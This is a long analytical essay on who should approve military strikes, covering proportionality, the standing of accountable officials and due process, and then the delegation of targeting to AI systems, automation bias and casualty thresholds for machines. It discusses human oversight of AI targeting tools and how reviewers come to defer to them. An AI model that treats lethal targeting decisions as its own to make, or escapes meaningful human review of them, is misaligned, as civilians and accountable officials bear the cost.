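Supporters of the "not yet" view can point to how much has been written down fairly recently. States first put the modern rule of proportionality into a treaty in 1977, and the detailed American method for estimating harm is newer. However, most of this progress concerns which facts matter and how to estimate them. Ted van Baarda, writing for the International Society for Military Ethics in Europe, says that neither military ethics nor humanitarian law has defined the comparison between civilian harm and military advantage precisely enough. Decades of failure are only weak evidence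 that the task is impossible, since governments have had little wish to succeed.

They have good reasons not to want an exact rule. If an army announced that it would accept 50 civilian deaths to destroy a headquarters, its enemy could protect the headquarters by keeping 51 civilians inside. North Vietnam exploited American restraint in a similar way. Officers could also come to treat the figure as an allowance. A minister who signed such a rule would have to publicly defend the number of foreign deaths it accepted, which might be embarrassing even if the number were morally correct.

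Some armed forces seem to have written part of that rule. According to Gersten, the American cut-off values in Afghanistan depended on the importance of the target, and Israel's order of 7 October 2023 reportedly set a limit that covered even the lowest-ranking fighters. These limits attach a number of civilian lives to a kind of target, which is very close to assigning the coefficient that Sulitzeanu-Kenan said nobody could name. These limits may have been wrong, and McDowell could cite them as examples of mechanical rules going wrong. But they show that commanders were willing to put numbers on the comparison when they wanted faster decisions, so the absence of a number from public doctrine is poor evidence that they thought the task impossible.

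## Why the decision might belong to accountable officials

A retired targeting officer who now runs a private consultancy might have better judgment than anyone in government. Given 100 old strike files, she might decide 97 correctly, while the defence secretary decides 90 correctly. If approving strikes is only a matter of skill, the government should hire her to do it instead. Many people would object even if they trusted her record, because she holds no public office and voters cannot remove her.

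Their objection is about political standing, the right to make a decision in a community's name, which depends on office and accountability as well as skill. Similarly, a law professor who follows a trial closely may know the right sentence better than the judge does, but she has no authority to impose it. Even if the law fixed the exact sentence, a court would still have to impose it.

Applied to strikes, the argument has four steps:

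1. Killing in war is an act of a political community, and its members share some responsibility for it.
2. It is the community's act only if someone entitled to act in its name decides on it.
3. Skill alone doesn't give anyone that entitlement.
4. Some strikes therefore need approval from an official with standing, even if someone else would judge them better.

If the decision belongs to officials because they are accountable for it, a defence secretary with mediocre military judgment could be the right approver. Even with an exact rule for "excessive" civilian harm, the country would still need an official to adopt the rule on its behalf and answer for the deaths it allowed.

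### Acting in citizens' name

Two Israeli legal scholars, Dorfman and Harel, give the fullest defence of the second step in *The Case Against Privatization*. They argue that a private person who does what a state has ordered has not carried out the state's order. A mercenary may shoot the same enemy soldier that a regular soldier would have shot, but on their view the killing is not the state's act, so it fails to serve the public purpose meant to justify it.

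*What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?* (Volokh, 2026) criticizes Dorfman and Harel's theory but sets it out in detail. Dorfman and Harel distinguish acting for people from acting in their name. A guardian who chooses a treatment for an unconscious patient acts for the patient, whereas a lawyer who follows a client's instructions acts in the client's name. Officials act in citizens' name when they defer to the citizens' point of view rather than follow their own. They argue that citizens then ought to take some responsibility for the decision and can't remain indifferent to it, although nobody may prosecute them.

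Officials can't consult the public about every decision, so Dorfman and Harel set two conditions. Officials must work out together, in a shared practice, what the public interest requires, and politicians must be able to step in and change that practice. The consultant would fail this test even if she sincerely tried to think like the state, because orders leave a lot of discretion and there is no existing official view for her to look up.

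Dorfman and Harel apply this to war and hold that every action in it must be attributable to the sovereign. They limit the claim to wars fought for a state's own legitimate interests, such as self-defence, and exclude humanitarian interventions. That limit makes the theory an awkward account of strike approval, because an air force would use much the same procedure in both kinds of war.

*Inherently Public Goods* (Dorfman and Harel, 2024) requires the person who wages war to be a public official. This excludes a consultant, but it gives no reason to send the decision on a strike to the defence secretary in Washington rather than leave it with a colonel. The colonel is also a public official. He belongs to a shared practice, and civilian leaders can change his orders.

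### Why an elected official

One argument for leaving the decision to accountable officials is democratic. Some strikes put the whole country at risk, for example by killing a neighbouring state's soldiers and starting a second war. Citizens would have to live with the consequences, so they should be able to remove whoever took the risk. They can't vote out a colonel, but they can vote out a president, who can dismiss a defence secretary, so moving the decision up brings it closer to the voters. This would explain why the risk of diplomatic trouble can make a target sensitive even if the strike is easy to judge.

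Dorfman and Harel (2015), in *Against Privatization as Such*, make a related argument about public services in general, warning that privatization erodes citizens' shared responsibility and political engagement. The legal philosopher John Gardner replied, according to Jotwell's summary, that we should ask how people can best protect themselves against misrule, not which activities are essentially public. On this approach, a defence secretary's title matters only if someone can effectively oversee him.

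Holding office can also make officials feel less responsible. Nagel observed in *Ruthlessness in Public Life* that an office seems to separate its holders from their actions, but he argued that the actions are still their own. He accepted that a defence secretary may owe special service to one country, and that public institutions may rightly give more weight to overall results than private people do. But he denied that the power to kill thousands relaxes the prohibitions on harming others. So a strike must respect those prohibitions as well as be approved by an official with the standing to do so. A president's signature doesn't make a strike on the post office acceptable if it would kill an excessive number of residents.

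### Whether officials really represent citizens

Volokh doubts that anyone can act in the public's name in Dorfman and Harel's sense. If a friend asks about his tastes and then buys him a present, he says, the friend has still made the choice. He finds the idea even less plausible when millions of citizens disagree about a war. Dorfman and Harel reply that officials need only represent people well enough, and that citizens may agree on a procedure even when they disagree about a decision. Volokh thinks this gives up most of the original idea.

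Volokh's examples also weaken the case for having elected officials approve strikes. Dorfman and Harel accept election committees that politicians can't direct, because the public may reasonably decide that political control would do harm. By the same reasoning, a public that feared reckless presidents could let an independent board of experts approve strikes.

They also concede that private employees could count as public officials if they met both conditions, though they call this case "fantastic". The consultant might gain standing if Congress created a post for her and let the defence secretary overrule her. That seems right, and it makes the standing argument more modest, because the argument then requires someone whom the community has put in office and can control, not necessarily a politician.

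Other writers on mercenaries would not necessarily exclude her, even as a private contractor. Fabre argues that mercenarism can be morally legitimate under certain conditions. Cordelli (*The wrong of mercenarism*, 2023) thinks a state should not hire private fighters for ground combat, mainly because it can't validly buy the right to decide whether they must stay and risk death. Cordelli's objection doesn't cover jobs with little danger, such as operating drones, and presumably doesn't cover approving strikes from an office either.

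### The price of standing, and who pays it

In the opening example, the defence secretary makes ten mistakes in 100 files and the consultant makes three. Anyone who prefers the secretary because the secretary has the standing to decide must accept seven more mistakes for the sake of self-government. Citizens of the country that strikes get most of the benefit of self-government, while foreign civilians may suffer much of the harm from the extra mistakes.

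Civilians endangered by a strike abroad never gave the defence secretary any authority, and an American election gives a family in Yemen no reason to accept a decision that puts them at risk. Someone who thinks accountability to voters gives officials the standing to decide can reply that this standing was never meant to justify the strike to the family. Any justification has to come from the threat, the limits on civilian harm and the lack of a safer alternative.

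A government can limit the harm from an accountable official's poor judgment by also requiring a recommendation from skilled officers. If the defence secretary may approve only strikes that the best available officers recommend, a wrongful strike would require mistakes by both. The secretary's poor judgment would then mostly block strikes that should have gone ahead. American procedure for sensitive targets is fairly close to this, because a target folder normally reaches Washington with a commander's support. A president who orders a strike against the staff's advice removes this protection.

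Joseph Raz's theory of authority raises a different objection. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that an authority is normally legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by obeying it than by deciding for themselves. A colonel already has a reason not to kill too many civilians. If he is better than the defence secretary at judging how many is too many, Raz's test gives him no reason to defer on that question just because the secretary outranks him.

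But the colonel also has a reason not to drag his country into a new war on his own initiative. He probably acts on that reason better by deferring to an elected government, even if it is worse at reading drone footage. So Raz's test can support having Washington decide on politically dangerous strikes and the colonel decide on ordinary ones. It can't be used to determine whether a strike is permissible towards the residents, because nobody is giving the residents directives that they might do better to follow.

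### Approving a process without seeing the strike

In 2012 Barack Obama said that "ultimately I'm responsible for the process". The Intercept noted that this fits the leaked Pentagon slide, which showed him approving each target but not each strike. A president who designs a process can fairly answer for its predictable mistakes, even if he never judges an individual strike.

Dorfman and Harel's theory allows this because it doesn't require minute-by-minute direction, which would be unworkable since soldiers in a firefight can't ask a minister about each shot. But politicians can correct a practice only if they find out what it does. In September 2012, a strike in Yemen killed 12 civilians, including three children and a pregnant woman, and no alleged militants. The Yemeni government paid restitution. The Intercept reported three years later that the United States had never offered an explanation.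 If Obama was responsible for the process, his responsibility should have included finding out why it failed and telling the families.

Voters also knew too little to judge President Obama. They re-elected him in November 2012 without being able to read the procedure for approving strikes, and the government released his 2013 rules only in 2016, when he could not run again. Members of Congress can review secret files on voters' behalf, as Senator Tim Kaine did after the boat strikes, but they can't tell voters everything they find.

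A government often has good reason to hide a strike beforehand and to protect its informants afterwards. Permanent secrecy about the reasons for a strike is much harder to reconcile with the view that elected leaders should decide because they can answer for it. A government that refers strikes to them on that basis should want the public to learn the reasons eventually, but one that mainly wants to limit political embarrassment has no such motive. The American record fits a concern with embarrassment better, although the need to protect sources accounts for some of the secrecy.

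### Process before a targeted killing

Accountability to voters does not help a person whom officials have wrongly put on a target list. *Enhancing Due Process in Targeted Killing* (Pearlstein, 2013) considers what the US Constitution might require for that person. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to deprive anyone of life without due process of law. Courts decide how much process is due by weighing the person's interest, the government's interest and the chance that extra safeguards would prevent mistakes. In 2004 the Supreme Court held that a US citizen detained as an alleged Taliban fighter was entitled to learn the factual basis for his detention and dispute it before a neutral decision-maker.

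Pearlstein found that the Pentagon's 2013 targeting doctrine gave targets no notice or hearing, before or after a strike. Urgency could not always excuse this, because the government apparently had Anwar al-Awlaki, a US citizen and al-Qaeda preacher, on its lists for at least a year before a drone strike killed him in Yemen in 2011.

She proposed four changes for strikes outside active war zones:

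- The government should publicly name the groups it considers itself at war with. In 2013 a senior Pentagon official was unsure, when testifying to a Senate committee, whether a formal list of al-Qaeda's co-belligerents existed.
- A military professional should act as an opposition advocate and argue against each planned strike, using an independent review of the evidence.
- Officials should need more than "reasonable certainty" about a target. She thought that Obama's "near certainty" standard came closer to what the Constitution required.
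- If a proper hearing beforehand is impossible, an independent arbiter should hold one afterwards.

An advocate could help catch a mistaken identity, for example if the man in a target file shared his name with a local teacher. The advocate would be a poor substitute for the man himself, who might prove where he had been. But warning the man could let him escape if he really was an attacker. Pearlstein's public notice would at least give someone wrongly linked to a named group a chance to protest.

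These proposals mainly address mistakes of fact. Pearlstein cites a small set of interviews about Iraq and Afghanistan that attributed 70% of collateral damage incidents to mistaken identity, 22% to weapons malfunctions and 8% to deliberate decisions that the military advantage outweighed the harm. She thought extra procedure could do little about the deliberate decisions, because they depend on policy goals that the public should know about and debate. Her argument suggests that trained people should test the facts, while politically accountable people should defend the value judgments.

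The proposals may not protect most targets, who are not Americans. When Pearlstein wrote, the Supreme Court had never decided whether the Constitution protects non-citizens abroad from targeted killing. Even when the target is a citizen, a hearing after the strike has been hard to get. In 2014 a federal judge dismissed a damages suit by relatives of Awlaki and his 16-year-old son, whom another strike killed two weeks after his father.

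### What accountability would have to include

If standing depends on accountability, an official can't acquire it just by saying "I take responsibility". Other people need to know what the official decided and why, and they need some power to respond. American law provides parts of this:

| Requirement | What it would involve | American law and practice |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publishing who approved a strike, under which rules and with what result, as soon as this is safe | A yearly report to Congress on civilian casualties; orders and approvers' names can stay secret |
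| Reasons | Explaining why the strike was lawful and worth the harm | No general duty to explain a strike to the public or to victims' families |
| Inquiry | An investigation by someone outside the approval chain | Military investigations, inspectors general and congressional committees; no general right to an independent hearing |
| Possible sanction | Loss of office, discipline or prosecution | Elections, dismissal, impeachment and criminal law, including military justice |

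Even where these arrangements exist, they can fail because of timing. In the midterm elections of November 2026, voters could punish the president's party for the deaths at the Minab school, but they had no official account of who had approved the target or what that person knew.

Sanctions are also weaker in practice than on paper. Nagel noted that Robert McNamara and McGeorge Bundy, who had helped run the Vietnam War, went on to lead the World Bank and the Ford Foundation. Impeachment depends on votes in Congress, where the president's party may hold a majority.

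Of all the officials who might approve a strike, the president is the hardest to prosecute. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave former presidents absolute immunity from prosecution for using their core constitutional powers, and at least presumptive immunity for their other official acts. A colonel who ordered an unlawful strike could face a court-martial. Moving the decision from the colonel to the president therefore gives it to someone more accountable to voters, at least in a first term, but less accountable to the courts.

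## What approval chains imply for delegating strikes to machines

Voters and courts cannot hold software accountable, which matters a great deal for the final approval of a strike but much less for drawing a hazard area on a map. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that objections to one kind of military system often don't apply to another, so critics should specify which system they mean. An approval chain contains at least five tasks a machine might take over: finding targets, estimating casualties, routing the file to the right approver, weighing harm against advantage, and authorising the attack.

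### Which tasks machines do now

Finding targets is probably the task that has changed most. The main American system is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon made a formal programme in March 2026, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the think tank CSIS. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, a spring 2026 CNN report by Lyngaas, cites several sources who said that AI tools such as Anthropic's Claude had sifted intelligence in the Iran war and flagged possible targets for commanders. Retired General Michael Kurilla, a former head of Central Command, said the command's system could handle more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours. None of this establishes how many targets came from Claude, or how many of its suggestions officers rejected.

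In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported on a system called Lavender, which rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. Six anonymous intelligence officers told the magazine that Lavender had flagged as many as 37,000 people. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the person was male, although the army knew that about 10% of the flags were wrong. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. At 20 seconds each, one officer could have checked all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

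The Israeli military denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom forces could attack. After the Associated Press reported in February 2025 on Israel's use of American commercial AI models, the military said that AI helped its analysts find targets but that the analysts examined each one independently, together with senior officers. The dispute may be partly about wording, because a database becomes a target list if officers treat a high score as enough reason to attack. The public has only anonymous testimony and official denials as evidence of whether officers did so.

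Software has helped to estimate casualties for much longer. In 2003, American planners used a program nicknamed "bugsplat" to predict blast damage. Kingsley's New York Times investigation found that Israeli officers often estimated how many people were in a building from mobile phone use across the surrounding neighbourhood. This method requires no advanced AI, and even with a better program, the phones may be in a different building.

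Routing is the easiest task to automate when the orders set a numerical threshold, because a program only has to compare the estimate with it. Maven already moves detected targets into a queue for military leaders. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said staff used to move targets by hand between eight or nine systems.

The Pentagon maintains that people still weigh the harm and authorise the strike. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, quotes an official as saying that the Pentagon's AI did not "autonomously select or strike targets". Some defensive weapons already select and strike targets on their own, at least against incoming fire. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, cites the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome, which pick out and engage threats once someone has switched them on.

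### What it means for a human to decide

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee in spring 2026, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." That may well be true of who gives the final order, but legal experts told Lyngaas that the speed of AI raises new questions about when, and how often, a human needs to be involved. The law holds commanders responsible for targeting decisions but doesn't explicitly limit where in the process they may use AI. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs, said that investigators of a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence, including any AI output behind it. A commander could therefore have formal authority and legal responsibility for a decision that software largely determined.

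Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, applies this worry to agents built on large language models, which can plan their own steps and use other tools. If a commander asks which of several trucks is carrying a hostage, an agent might detect a patch of blue that matches the hostage's clothes, direct another sensor at that truck, and report a probable answer. By then it has selected which reports to rely on and how to reconcile conflicting ones. Davidovic concludes that armies cannot justifiably use such agents to combine battlefield data for lethal operations, even if a person approves each attack. She acknowledges that it is unclear to what extent armies have done so.

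Human staff also filter what a general sees, so the general's judgment already depends on theirs. But a general can question an analyst, and over time learns whose doubts to take seriously. An agent can also explain its answer, but the explanation may not describe how the agent reached it.

### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense issued the main American policy on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires weapon designs to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not define "appropriate". Other governments' wording is only slightly more exact. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement" and the "meaningful human control" that 42 states called for in September 2025.

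The directive treats a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A missile that homes in on a tank its crew has chosen is only semi-autonomous, whereas a drone that searches a valley and chooses a tank to attack is autonomous. CSIS researchers want the definition to cover targeting software as well, because software that chose targets and sent drones to hit them would be making the same selection as an autonomous weapon.

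The directive requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before development and again before forces use it, but it bans no particular weapon, as the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told Breaking Defense (2023). The exemptions mainly cover supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent. The Pentagon has treated these weapons much as it treats sensitive targets, by setting a loose standard and naming the people who apply it. But the reviewers approve a type of weapon before anyone knows where it will strike, so they can't weigh the danger to residents of a particular apartment block against the military value of a particular command post.

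Little is known about how the reviewers interpret "appropriate". According to a Pentagon statement quoted by DefenseScoop (2023), no weapon had needed the review by March 2019, more than six years after the policy began. Since the 2023 revision, officials have declined to discuss particular weapons.

In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command, but it does not define "appropriate" either. The deadline was 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. A Senate committee approved more detailed rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Senate Democrats then blocked the chamber's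 defence bill in protest at the Iran war, and the bill had not advanced by October, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*.

Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy focuses on adopting the technology quickly. It calls for experiments with AI agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and for contracts that let the military use AI models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted humans to keep the final decision to use force, and fell out with the Pentagon over its conditions.

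The Joint Chiefs' unreleased targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, goes further. According to the Bloomberg report, it describes a future move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also warns against over-reliance on AI and keeps commanders responsible. Hegseth plans a new autonomous warfare command that should reach its first working stage by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

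### Training on cases instead of rules

Engineers no longer have to write a rule for what counts as "excessive". They could instead train a system on thousands of strike files, each with an experienced commander's decision, and the system might then match commanders on new files even if nobody could explain how. When Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argued in 2015 that machines could not exercise moral judgment, they relied on the premise that programmers can't encode a rule nobody can write. McDowell also thought ethics can't be codified, but he thought people learn moral judgment through training, so his view doesn't by itself rule out a trained system.

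Someone could reply that a trained system is still just a very long rule, because a patient clerk with no moral sense could work through its arithmetic by hand. If so, a system that reliably matched good commanders' decisions would be evidence against McDowell. Neither side can settle by argument alone how well such a system would perform.

The best objection concerns the training cases, because the officers whom Statman and colleagues surveyed disagreed widely about how many civilian deaths would be acceptable in a strike on a headquarters. A system trained on their responses might choose a number near the median, which many of them would reject. Engineers could measure how closely the system matched the officers, but not whether its answers were right.

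Two systems could also give the same answers on all 5,000 training files and different answers on the next one, because those files don't determine the right answer for a new case. McDowell's pupil, who added 2 correctly up to 1000, had also matched every example. This objection is weaker than it was in 2015, since a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about bakeries and might well predict a queue outside one at ten past six. But a commander still couldn't know in advance which ordinary fact the model would fail to take into account.

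### Error rates that nobody has measured

If an army refers strikes to senior officers because they make fewer mistakes, the most junior decision-maker could be a machine, and the referral formula for surgeons and colonels would apply to it too. Suppose the machine is wrong 12% of the time, a colonel is wrong 10% of the time, and asking the colonel means a loss of 1 unit. Under the formula, the machine should decide alone unless a wrong decision would mean a loss of more than 50 units. If the machine were wrong only 9% of the time, it would never need to ask the colonel in order to reduce mistakes.

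The Phalanx gun fits this reasoning fairly well. A missile may be seconds from the ship, so the crew could die if the gun's operators stopped to ask for approval. The navy can also test the gun against target drones.

It is much harder to measure how often a machine misidentifies people in a city. If investigators check n independent strikes and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 3 ÷ n. To show a rate below 1%, an army would need about 300 strikes in a row without a mistake, each verified on the ground, and the Pentagon's investigators have rarely visited strike sites.

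The machine's error rate could also change once it was in use. An enemy who learned that it looked for radio masts could put them on apartment blocks. Its mistakes could also be more widespread than an officer's, because a thousand copies of a program could mistake market stalls for missile launchers on the same night, while a colonel would make that mistake in only one sector.

An army would therefore have to keep recording a machine's errors, because it can't otherwise use the error rate to justify the machine's authority. The Government Accountability Office asked ten officials about their military AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The Pentagon office for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts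 by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

### Accuracy without standing

If a strike needs approval from someone accountable, a machine could not give that approval however accurate it was, because voters could not remove it and a court could not try it. A machine that decided 99 files out of 100 correctly would be no more entitled to approve a strike than the retired consultant who decided 97 correctly.

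The most serious objection is that an official could adopt the machine's decisions in advance. A defence secretary might sign an order allowing one system to attack missile launchers in an empty stretch of desert for 30 days, and take responsibility for every strike. For Dorfman and Harel, politicians need not direct each act as long as they can step in. On this view, the order is the community's decision and the machine only carries it out.

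This seems right for the desert, because the secretary can foresee fairly well what the order will permit. But an order to attack "command posts" in a city would require the machine to judge repeatedly how many neighbours' lives a command post was worth. The secretary would then be promising to answer for judgments that nobody in office had made. So the standing argument does not rule out machines, but it limits how broad their orders can be.

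Citizens may also refuse to let machines act in their name. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. But a survey doesn't give machines the standing to act for citizens or take it away, and support could grow if people came to trust the systems.

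### A casualty threshold for machines

One compromise would let a machine approve strikes with low estimates of civilian casualties, say five or fewer, and refer the rest to a person. The machine could approve an attack on an isolated radar at once, but it would have to refer the attack on the post office to a commander.

The machine's own estimate of civilian harm would then determine which strikes a human hears about. Suppose 100 of the strikes an army considers would harm more than five civilians, and the machine correctly flags 80 of those for commanders to review. The other 20 go ahead without review, so even a perfect commander could not stop them. Those 20 most need a second look, because the machine has underestimated their harm.

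A strike's expected casualties can also fall below the threshold when it might kill dozens of people. If a house has a 90% chance of being empty and a 10% chance of having 40 people inside, the expected number of people is four, so the strike falls below the threshold. A better rule would refer any strike with more than a 1% chance of causing more than five casualties, but the machine would still be estimating that chance.

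People also have to check the machine's low estimates. A separate team could make its own estimates from different data, which would help most where the machine's data was out of date. Officers could also review a random sample. In the example, if the machine raised no false alarms, 920 strikes would fall below the threshold, including 20 dangerous ones. A 5% sample would contain 46 strikes, and on average only one would be dangerous. Sampling would save few people directly, but over several months it could show how often the machine was wrong.

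If the machine approved 400 strikes with an estimate of two casualties each, the estimates would total 800 without any strike being referred to a human, while a single strike with an estimate of 12 would go to a general. To limit the total, an army could, for example, require human approval once the estimates for a week reached 50, which would happen after 25 strikes at two casualties each. Israel's short-lived daily limit of October 2023 worked similarly.

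A strike below the civilian-harm threshold can still be disproportionate, so the machine would have to weigh civilian lives against military advantage. Only a threshold of zero avoids this, because the machine could then attack only when no civilian harm was expected. That is the most defensible version of the proposal, though it still relies on the machine to identify the target and detect who is nearby. Few strikes in a crowded city would qualify, so commanders there would gain little of the speed they wanted.

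### A human signature at high tempo

Keeping a person in charge of every approval helps only if that person sometimes overrules the machine. People may fail to do so because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice even when there is good reason to doubt it. Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested for this bias in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). In a simulated drone mission, participants briefly saw images of enemies and civilians, then identified one from memory and chose whether to fire. A robot then gave a randomly generated opinion. When it disagreed, participants changed their answer about 60% of the time in one experiment and about two-thirds of the time in the other. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

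These were students and online volunteers, and no lives depended on their decisions. Professionals do better, but not always by much. In 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had been trained to use AI critically. Doctors who saw only correct advice from a chatbot scored about 85% on a set of diagnoses, while those whose advice contained deliberate mistakes in half the cases scored about 73%.

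Time pressure may make the problem worse. In an experiment published in 2025, Emely Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate how much of a tissue sample was tumour. AI advice improved their overall performance, but in 7% of cases it led them to abandon a correct estimate. This was no more frequent under time pressure, but when it happened, hurried experts moved further towards the wrong advice.

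None of these experiments involved officers approving real strikes. Such officers may be more cautious because of the stakes, or less cautious because they are exhausted. Training could also help. In a 2024 experiment, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults to identify aircraft. They found that people who knew a little about AI were the most prone to automation bias, and that the bias levelled off among those who knew the most.

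Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets and 100 are wrong. An officer who judged each file independently might catch 70 of the mistakes. If the officer deferred to the system in six out of ten disagreements, as Holbrook's participants did, the officer would stop only 28 wrong strikes and approve the other 72. That is still fewer than the 100 that would go ahead without review. If the independent officer also wrongly rejected 30% of the 900 good targets, deference would reduce those refusals from 270 to 108. Commanders would notice this benefit sooner than the wrong strikes, so the strike cell would seem to be working better.

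An army could test how well its approvers catch mistakes by adding files with known mistakes to the queue, much as airport security agencies show screeners false images of weapons. If officers caught 40 of 50 planted mistakes when reviewing 20 files a day but only five when reviewing 200, commanders would know roughly how many more mistakes they miss at the faster pace. Commanders could then hire more approvers or propose fewer strikes.
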